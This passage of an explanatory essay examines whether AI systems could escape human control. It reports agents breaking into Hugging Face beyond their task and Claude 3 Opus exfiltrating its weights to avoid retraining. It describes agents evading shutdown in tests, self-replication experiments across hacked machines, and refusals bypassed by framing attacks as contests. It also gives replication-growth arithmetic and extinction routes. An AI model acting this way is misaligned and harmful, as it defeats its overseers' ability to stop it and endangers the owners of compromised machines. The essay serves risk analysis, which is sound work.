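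A better reason for calm is that OpenAI had removed the protections its customers' versions have. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI gave models the harness and instructions from Codex, its coding product, and their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the earlier rate. It also found that the reviewing model it offers Codex customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI was testing its own products, and nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the results. Still, they make it much less likely that an ordinary customer's agent would have behaved this way.

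Other people's agents are more worrying, because anyone who runs an open-weight or stolen model can leave the protections out. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately, in more sophisticated attacks than this one. The July attack was also not an isolated case. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had used exposed login credentials to write to Hugging Face. METR, citing an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

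OpenAI was also able to stop its agents, which supports premise (3). The agents were capable hackers and had reached deep into two companies' systems, and they still stopped when OpenAI ended their runs. But the shutdown did not help Hugging Face, which had removed the agents from its systems a week earlier. It worked because the agents' models had never left the computers that OpenAI controlled.

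## Copying across machines: the self-replication experiment of 2026

If OpenAI's agents had copied their weights to machines elsewhere in July, those copies would have kept running after OpenAI ended the original runs. Two months before the attack, Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) that current models can make such copies, at least when the other machine is poorly protected.

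### Earlier tests of replication

Researchers had previously tested parts of the process. RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, split replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights, installing them on new hardware and keeping the copy running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. But the tasks were separate, so a model that passed most of them might still have failed to do them in sequence.

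In the same year, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in China had a model carry out the whole copying process. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the destination machine. Air and colleagues, who describe both studies, also required a model to break into the destination machine.

METR's *Rogue Replication Threat Model* treated self-replication as a distinct kind of threat in 2024, involving autonomous agents that acquire resources for themselves and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues recount that developers have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays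 a model's release. Over much of the same period, models' success rate in replication tests by the UK's AI Security Institute rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### What the agents had to do

In each run, Palisade's researchers put an agent on one machine and a website with a security flaw on another. They instructed the agent to break in and install a full copy of a model and its harness, then left it alone. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests on the second machine, but the copy did not have to attack anything.

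The targets were easy. Each website had one simple, common flaw and none of the firewalls, rate limits or intrusion detection that a company might use. Each website also held login details for the underlying machine, which real websites rarely do. That machine had enough disk space and suitable chips. The agent's instructions named the machine, so the agent did not have to search for a target.

The experiment therefore measured whether a model can copy itself when somebody asks it to and it can reach a suitable machine. It did not measure whether a model would try without being asked, or whether it could find such a machine on the open internet.

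### How often they succeeded

Air and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the instructions. The table gives the results for the one target they used with every model. The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Whose weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
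| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
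| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

If refusals count as failures, the success rate falls from 33% to 27% for Qwen3.6-27B, from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B. The higher rates are more relevant for a determined attacker with an open-weight model, who can remove the refusals by further training. The Qwen models' refusals were also inconsistent, and the researchers could get round them by presenting the break-in as a hacking contest or a safety test.

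The Claude and GPT results are not self-replication in the strict sense. Both are hosted models, so agents running on them have no access to their weights, and the researchers had them copy Qwen3.5-122B instead. The copy is therefore a different attacker and, on these results, a less capable one. Air and colleagues included the hosted models to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they catch up.

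Success rates rose quickly from one model generation to the next. Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% in nine months, and OpenAI's from 0% to 33% in seven. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded in 13% of its runs, while its predecessor of the same size never succeeded. Most of these rates are based on only 30 to 50 runs. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 47%, so its tie with GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that the two are equally capable. The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

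The older Claude models were already good enough at breaking in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. By Opus 4.6, the models had become better at moving a large file, installing the software and getting the model running. Developers want their models to be good at this ordinary technical work, so models will probably keep getting better at it even if nobody trains them to replicate.

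### Three hops in under three hours

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They set up four machines with AI chips, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single instruction. It broke into the second machine, installed itself there and passed the instruction on. The copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. Each website had a different flaw, and the instruction did not explain how to exploit any of them. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, with no human help. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

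This was one successful chain, and the researchers had arranged for each machine to find the next under the same name. A larger set of tests with Qwen3.5-122B gives a better idea of reliability. Excluding refusals, agents produced a working copy in 9% of runs at the second hop and 6% at the third. The copies gained full control of their targets in 94% and 96% of these runs, compared with 64% for the original, though the target websites were different. Copying had not obviously made them worse at hacking, and they mostly failed while installing the next copy.

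The chain fully met the mobility condition, as far as movement between machines goes. The copies could have become many. They were self-sufficient only in the weak sense that each could run without an operator or the machine it came from, while people still supplied the electricity and maintained the hardware. Nobody was harmed, and the researchers could stop the copies easily because they controlled all four machines. If the machines had belonged to strangers, people in four countries would have had to find and remove the copies, and any copy they missed could have started again.

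### Would an agent copy itself without orders?

The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its tests, even as the models became better at replicating. Attempts have occurred in more contrived conditions. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

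In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told each agent that it was running as a service on a cluster and had to keep that service continuously available. An automated process then kept removing instances of the service to free up resources. To pass the final stage, an agent had to set up a separate installation that this process could not reach.

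Of the 21 model variants, 14 never escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70% of runs, one version of DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Many others only added instances to the installation that the process was already cutting back. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview escaped in 20% of runs but exceeded three instances in 80%, so it used a lot of resources to little effect.

The agents were carrying out their instructions, so their behavior is not evidence of a survival instinct. The copies stayed inside a cluster that the operator controlled, and none of the models is newer than mid-2025. The test is still relevant to premise (3), the claim that people can switch AI off. An agent told to keep a service running has a reason to undo a shutdown, even without any wish to survive, unless the operator also tells it when to let the service stop.

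### How quickly defenders would have to work

A simple calculation shows when a population of copies grows and when it dies out. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody has measured its inputs outside a laboratory.

Copies made per copy = suitable targets tried per day × success rate × days a copy survives

A suitable target is a machine that the agent can reach, with a flaw the agent might exploit and the chips to run the model. The population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before defenders remove it, and shrinks if the average is below one.

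Suppose each copy tries one suitable target a day and succeeds 33% of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did. Defenders must then remove copies within about three days on average to keep their number from growing, since 1 × 0.33 × 3 ≈ 1. At a success rate of 6%, they have about seventeen days. The table shows the longest a copy can survive, on average, without the population growing.

| Success rate | One target every ten days | One target a day | Ten targets a day |
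|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | About 167 days | About 17 days | About 1.7 days |
| 19% | About 53 days | About 5 days | About 13 hours |
| 33% | About 30 days | About 3 days | About 7 hours |
| 81% | About 12 days | About 1.2 days | About 3 hours |

Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents about two days after they first got into its servers. If every defender removed copies that quickly, copies that tried one target a day and succeeded 33% of the time would die out, because each would produce an average of only 0.66 new copies before being removed. Many organisations are slower, however. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that put the median time to detect an intrusion at ten days. In ten days, each copy would produce an average of 3.3 more.

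A large clean-up may not end the problem. Removing 99% of 1,000 copies leaves ten, which must grow a hundredfold to recover. That takes fewer than seven doublings (2<sup>7</sup> = 128). If each copy attacks one target a day, succeeds 33% of the time and is left undisturbed, the population doubles in about two and a half days and returns to 1,000 in about sixteen. At a 6% success rate, recovery would take about eleven weeks, which gives defenders much more time to find the last ten.

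Small populations can also die out by chance. In a standard model of random births and deaths, the probability that ten copies and all their descendants die out is (1/R)<sup>10</sup>, where R is the average number of copies each copy makes. That probability is about 0.1% if R is 2 and about 39% if R is 1.1. Measures that bring R close to 1 are therefore useful even if they do not push it below 1.

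To prevent regrowth, defenders have to keep R down after the clean-up. Patching helped against WannaCry because every copy exploited the same flaw. Qwen3.6-27B exploited a different flaw at each hop, so one patch would not have stopped that chain. Defenders would have to improve security more generally, find intrusions faster or make suitable chips harder to reach.

### Chips, money and detection

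Most of the uncertainty is in the first term, the number of suitable targets. Few servers reachable from the internet have chips that can run these models. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding such servers that the agents can also break into, but they did not test that step. If a copy finds one suitable machine a month, even a 33% success rate gives defenders about three months to remove it before it replicates.

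The hardware obstacle is shrinking because smaller models are becoming more capable. Qwen3.5-122B needs two expensive data-centre chips, but Qwen3.6-27B did better with one, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that models of its size can run on consumer graphics cards. But a rogue AI based on a leading hosted model would first have to obtain its own weights, and might then need much more hardware than a single server.

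File size is unlikely to prevent copying between data centres. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about 16 minutes. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second needs about 13 hours. In some runs, the agent did not send the weights from its own machine. Nobody had suggested an alternative, but it found the same model on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there. An agent copying a popular open-weight model can therefore get the weights, the largest component, from a public website.

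An agent could also rent chips. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described this route in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An AI system could arrange to run on a cloud provider's hardware and then spread by hacking more machines or finding money, for example in bitcoin. Its developer could no longer unplug it, and whoever was paying might not know it was there.

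Air and colleagues put the price of renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so one copy would cost $24 to $48 a day and 1,000 copies $24,000 to $48,000. One copy could plausibly cover its rent through fraud or paid online work, if it were reliable enough. A thousand would need a substantial business, and the payments would leave records. A provider can cancel a rented server immediately, but it needs a reason to suspect a customer who pays on time and behaves like many others.

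Copies that spread by hacking leave different traces. They transfer very large files, put unusual loads on chips and scan networks for new targets. But companies that work with AI move large models every day, and the agents in Palisade's runs varied in how they transferred or installed the weights, so defenders would have no single pattern to look for. Each replication also took only 30 to 60 minutes, less time than most security teams need to investigate an alert.

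Existing defences may still be enough for now. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against security measures, though METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

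### Amodei's warning and its critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and used the scenario to argue that the industry should increase models' capabilities more slowly.

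Security specialists quickly objected. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Amodei had given few specifics and appeared to be extrapolating from agents whose safety filters OpenAI had switched off for a test. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security company, considered a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible and very expensive, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. The internet consists of many separate networks that use different technologies. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News (*Could AI really take over the internet?*) that this diversity is a defence because an attacker has no single operating system to compromise.

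Diversity is a good argument against a total takeover but a weaker one against wide damage, because an attacker does not have to compromise every network if most of them depend on the same few suppliers. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers. There was a similar failure in 2024, when a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to Gulf News.

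Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised an objection that bears more directly on the kill switch. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because it uses hijacked devices as they are, but AI agents need a model and the chips to run it. If the attackers use a hosted model, its provider can notice them and cut them off. If they use an open-weight model, they have to pay for the chips. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". His argument fits premise (3) well because he identifies a supply that people control. But he assumes that the attackers pay. In Palisade's experiment, the agents installed the model on chips they had broken into, so the chips' owner would have paid.

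Anthropic tried to answer the objections about size and chips in a post on 12 October. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that in its experiments, models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the separate tasks that replication requires and could replicate across a simplified test network, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic suggested that such models could gather enough computing power from cheap internet-connected devices, leaving no central point at which to shut them off. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), the company said small models could have the necessary abilities by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

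Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the post. He did not think that running a small model on cheap televisions amounted to a security crisis. His doubt is reasonable, because Anthropic sells AI models and a simplified test network leaves out much of what would slow a real replicator down. But Palisade independently reached a similar result with Qwen3.6-27B, a model in the same size range, so Anthropic is not the only source for the finding that small models can replicate under easy conditions. It is much less clear how they would do against defended machines. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Geo News that the likelihood of autonomous spread is unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

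Amodei's scenario would count as a societal catastrophe if it stopped essential services on a national or global scale. The botnet would have to be many and mobile, but it would not have to be self-sufficient, since people could still be running every power station it used. It would therefore be a much more dangerous counterexample than WannaCry to premise (1), that grave harm requires all three conditions. The botnet would not need to control the whole internet to cause such a catastrophe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who spoke to CBS News, expects that an incident like the one at Hugging Face could happen on a larger scale and be a disaster while most of the internet kept working.

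## Can AI do without people? The dispute over self-sufficiency

The idea that a dangerous AI has to be self-sufficient is most convincing when the danger is human extinction. A botnet of AI agents could rely on power stations that people run, but if humanity died out, nobody would be left to run them.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, describes one speaker's argument that current and near-future AI systems cannot survive, reproduce or maintain themselves without human infrastructure. The speaker thinks superintelligence will probably arrive before AI overcomes this weakness, so even very powerful AI would depend on people. If civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive. The speaker does not rule out such a collapse, so the argument is reassuring only about human extinction.

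### What a data centre needs when nobody comes to work

If everyone vanished overnight and left the machines running, coal and gas plants would stop when their fuel ran out or a safety system tripped, and nobody would restart them. Solar panels and dams could produce power for longer, but data centres mostly draw their electricity from a grid, which would probably fail early without operators to continuously match supply to demand. Backup generators typically have fuel for a few days at most. Cooling depends on the same power, and chips overheat within minutes if the pumps and fans stop.

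An AI system that kept some power flowing would next run short of parts. In a blog post on whether an AI could kill everyone and keep running, the research group AI Impacts estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years. If they last six, a stock of one million chips needs about 167,000 replacements a year to stay the same size. An AI might make its supply last for decades by running a tenth of its chips and storing the rest as spares, if the stored chips did not deteriorate and something could install them. But it would then have only a tenth of its computing power.

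Making new chips takes much more than a chip factory. The policy group ARI divides the AI sector into model development, data centres, chip design and manufacturing, and the systems that deliver AI to customers, all of which depend on outside infrastructure. An AI alone in the world would still need chips, even with no customers to serve. It would need high-purity quartz for silicon wafers, machines to etch the wafers, and metals for buildings and cables. ZNetwork, an activist site, cites an estimate that each gigawatt of data-centre power requires 30,000 tons of copper. It also reports that Indonesia is mining less copper because of shortages of sulphur, oil and gas. A shortage of one material can therefore hold up production several steps along the supply chain.

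All these materials have to travel, because the steps of chip production are spread around the world. AI Impacts notes that each step has only a few key suppliers. Ships, ports, trucks and roads would need fuel and repairs. An AI could simplify the chain by making cruder chips closer to the mines, but it would first have to build the factories.

### Would killing everyone be suicide for an AI?

AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably doom itself. A very intelligent system might work out how to run the whole supply chain, but it could not be confident of this without trying. Practising would be hard to hide, because people are more likely to notice an AI running chip factories or its own power grid than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or force skilled workers to help until it had learned their jobs, but it would need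 many people in many countries to cooperate.

In a comment on the post, a reader objected that its author had not tried to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and so had overlooked partial solutions, such as storing spare chips. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

The claim that AI could practise only under suspicion has another weakness. Companies want to automate power plants, mines and chip factories to save money. If they succeed, AI systems will practise openly, on the owners' instructions, and nobody will have reason to treat it as a warning.

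*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the dependence mathematically, treating humans and AI as two populations, with repeated shocks that damage the AI. If only people can restore the AI after a shock, harm to people weakens the AI too. The AI then does less harm, so the human population never falls to zero. If AI can restore itself quickly enough, its population can grow without limit, and this protection disappears.

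The result depends on the assumption that harm falls as AI becomes scarcer. This is reasonable for an AI that competes with people for land and electricity. But a virus that an AI released would keep spreading after the AI's chips lost power.

### What extinction would take

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove it by considering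 how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate.

They found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

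Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill roughly 99.99994% of the world's approximately 8.2 billion people to leave fewer than 5,000 alive. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

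The clearest threat came from greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, could make the planet uninhabitable. Industry can already mass-produce such gases, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a possible disproof of its hypothesis, but doesn't make clear what AI would contribute.

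From the scenarios, the team drew up four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice the plan
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The last is close to the self-sufficiency condition, and he argues it is necessary because an AI would have to hunt down survivors after society had begun to collapse.

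But surviving without maintainers requires less than full self-sufficiency. An AI that needed two years to find the last survivors would need electricity, working chips and some means of physical action for that long. It would not need to mine quartz or build a chip factory. Stockpiles could be enough, although keeping a power supply running for two years without people would be difficult.

The gas scenario may not need even that. As The Sociable summarises it, an AI would need to organise the manufacturing, hide what it was doing and have extinction as its objective. That list does not include survival without people. If the AI stockpiled enough gas and released it all at once, the planet would keep heating after the last data centre failed. The scenario is hard to reconcile with Vermeer's statement that an AI would need all four abilities, and is a possible counterexample to premise (1),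 that grave harm requires AI to be many, mobile and self-sufficient. But the plan is extremely demanding, because people would have to make hundreds of megatons of a dangerous gas for years without anyone stopping them.

Vermeer's doubts rest mostly on such obstacles. He argues that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and that in each the AI would have to overcome major constraints while people tried to stop it. He still accepts that somebody could build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development over a harm this uncertain, and recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI-safety research. The first three would help no matter who or what caused the danger.

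### Two forecasts of self-sufficient AI

An AI that could outlast humanity for good would need the whole industrial chain. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a forecasting target because she found "artificial general intelligence" too vague. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines it as a set of AI systems together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that would let them keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. "Indefinitely" here means until they approach hard physical limits.

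The definition covers deployment as well as ability. In the post, published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains that AI might be clever enough to run a power grid while people still did the work. If those people died, the AI might not be able to take over in time. She expects the gap between ability and deployment to be short because the AI industry adopts new technology quickly and faces little regulation. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

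Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagreed with Cotra on Twitter, and the two then discussed it with the interviewer Clara Collier in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee puts the chance that AI will be able to do without people within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra's probability for the next ten years is at least five times Lee's for the next twenty.

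Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years earlier, he visited Starship, a company whose robots deliver lunch, and wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back, rather than a missing invention. The self-driving car company Waymo took a long time to get from handling 99% of situations correctly to the much higher reliability it needed, and it now needs years more to build factories and obtain permits. Even after someone has a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects it to take another ten to twenty years to build the 100 million or one billion he thinks would be needed to replace people.

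### Hands and repairs

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra leans towards blaming the AI that controls them. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful, and factories are already building them. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move in many ways, and picking up something fragile is harder for a robot than dancing. Collier cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that today's sensors cannot record the signals that guide human hands, so developers have no data for training a robot's sense of touch. Others reply that robots can use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for what their cameras miss.

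Recent demonstrations give Cotra some support. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes a robot from the Chinese company AgiBot inserting optical modules in AI data centres with millimetre precision. Robotic arms from another company, Flexiv, plug memory cards and cooling fans into running servers, and a factory in Shanghai already uses the memory-card system. An AI would need such jobs done to keep its hardware working. But the robots performed them at a trade fair or in a prepared factory, and Flexiv's robots are not humanoid.

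Lee also worries about repair. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not worth buying. For a population of robots that has to maintain itself, the limit is easy to state:

Share of working time spent on upkeep = hours of labour per breakdown ÷ hours worked between breakdowns

In an invented example, a robot works around the clock for a week, or 168 hours, before it fails. If each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, including making and delivering the spare parts, upkeep takes about 12% of the robots' working time. If a repair takes more than 168 hours, the robots cannot keep themselves running, however many there are. This explains why Lee cares about reliability as much as the number of robots. A robot can be a good product if people repair it, even if it fails too often for a population of such robots to keep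 going without human help.

Cotra does not think AI has to succeed with robots. Superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Her newsletter post imagines microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that replicate within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, which would bypass most of the supply chain. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find something, but thinks it could take decades. Here they disagree about how quickly an intelligence far above the human level could invent new technology, which robot sales do not measure.

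### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and many learned this on the job. AI Impacts makes the same point and adds that other organisations have found such expertise difficult to copy.

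In Lee's example, billions of people with working hands are left to relearn the trade, whereas an AI without people would have to relearn it using robots and whatever power supply it could maintain.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that future AI may learn a new job much as a person would, by reading about it, doing it badly at first and improving. Her forecast assumes that companies automate physical and intellectual work in parallel, long before any emergency.

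Lee questioned how profitable it would be to replace a factory's workers, since this would save their salaries but might not make the factory produce chips much faster. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply. Collier pointed out that attempts to build factories in the United States run into a shortage of trained workers. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but was less sure that robots would help, since the shortage may be of expertise that Taiwanese specialists cannot easily pass on.

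American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026) reports that semiconductor, electronics and photonics companies in the United States and Canada ordered 97.6% more robots in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That fits Cotra's expectation that automation will spread through the industries AI depends on. But the order figures do not show which tasks people still do, and Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire somebody for the rest. Such a factory could be highly productive and still be unable to run without technicians.

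Cotra describes this difference with a three-stage scale. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she writes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would always have stopped its output entirely. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can first produce something by themselves, "parity" when removing the AI would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. A nearly automated factory can seem close to independence but still fall short of adequacy, because it would produce nothing without its remaining workers.

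Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn the physical work of AI production much faster than today's can. Much of her ten-year forecast therefore depends on AI speeding up AI research.

### People with cameras and earpieces

AI could come to need far fewer people before it needs none. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population supported by a thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces, so that the AI can see what they see and tell them what to do. The AI would supply the expertise, so the workers would not need any. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people completely, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

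Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would need. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands could be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee suggested tens of millions, then said he did not know whether it would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He expects the number to be large because the work is spread across many places. If an AI needs a material from a mine in Chile and a robot can do only 99% of the work there, somebody has to be at that mine to do the rest. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. Lee said that if a thousand bodies were enough, an AI could use unreliable robots and keep replacing them.

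Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to keep it going. She would like someone to map every step of AI production, count the people each step needs and track how the total changes. If the total were a million, an AI that wanted to act against humanity would need a large workforce to cooperate, but if it were a few hundred or a few thousand, a small group of volunteers or coerced workers would be enough.

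### Signs to watch, and the robots of 2026

Both would watch how many humanoid robots manufacturers build and what the robots can do. Cotra would also track how much robotic hands improve and how far automation spreads through chip and power production. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

Lee cares particularly about cost and ease of repair. He treats humanoid robots as an early warning because they can take over the tasks that specialised robots leave to people. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them to use. If robotics advanced quickly but few robots were humanoid, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

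The number of humanoid robots has risen rapidly. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) reports the International Federation of Robotics' first count, which left out consumer and military models. Estimates for 2026 differ widely, as ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) points out, but all are much higher. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports the latest, from the research firm Counterpoint, of more than 38,000 robots shipped worldwide.

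| Period | Source of the count | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | International Federation of Robotics (industrial and professional use) | About 7,000 sold |
| January–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 shipped |
| January–June 2026 | Counterpoint | Over 22,000 shipped |
| January–June 2026 | International Data (IDC) | Nearly 25,000 shipped |
| January–June 2026 | A Chinese industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | Over 30,000 shipped |
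| January–September 2026 | Counterpoint | Over 38,000 shipped |

Counterpoint expected more than 50,000 humanoid robots to ship in 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). If production then doubled every year, the total built since the start of 2026 would pass one million in 2030, 10 million in 2033, 100 million in 2036 and one billion in 2040. Production in 2030 alone would be 800,000. Market forecasts for that year include half a million, reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), and 1.2 million, from Bank of America, reported by TechCentral.ie. On numbers alone, Cotra's millions of robots could exist by the early 2030s, and even Lee's 100 million by about the end of her ten years.

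Lee questions whether today's machines are the start of that trend. Many of the robots sold in 2025 did no productive work, because buyers wanted them for collecting training data. Vedomosti attributes most of the growth in 2026 to services such as shops, theme parks and public transport, with industrial use still mainly in trials. Robots that greet theme park visitors would be little help with work such as copper mining.

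The shipment counts also don't show how long the robots last or who repairs them, which is what Lee most wants to know. AgiBot told the Global Times that long-term maintenance is a separate challenge from mass production (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). The figures so far make Cotra's forecast more plausible than the 2025 count did, but they are weak evidence about the abilities on which she and Lee disagree.

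### What dependence on people does not prevent

If Lee is right, an AI that wants to outlive humanity will need people for decades. By Vermeer's and AI Impacts' reasoning, it would then have a strong motive to keep some of them alive, but it would have no practical need to protect everyone else. Even 80 million workers, the top of Cotra's "tens of millions", would be about 1% of the world's population, though the AI would also need the people who feed and care for them.

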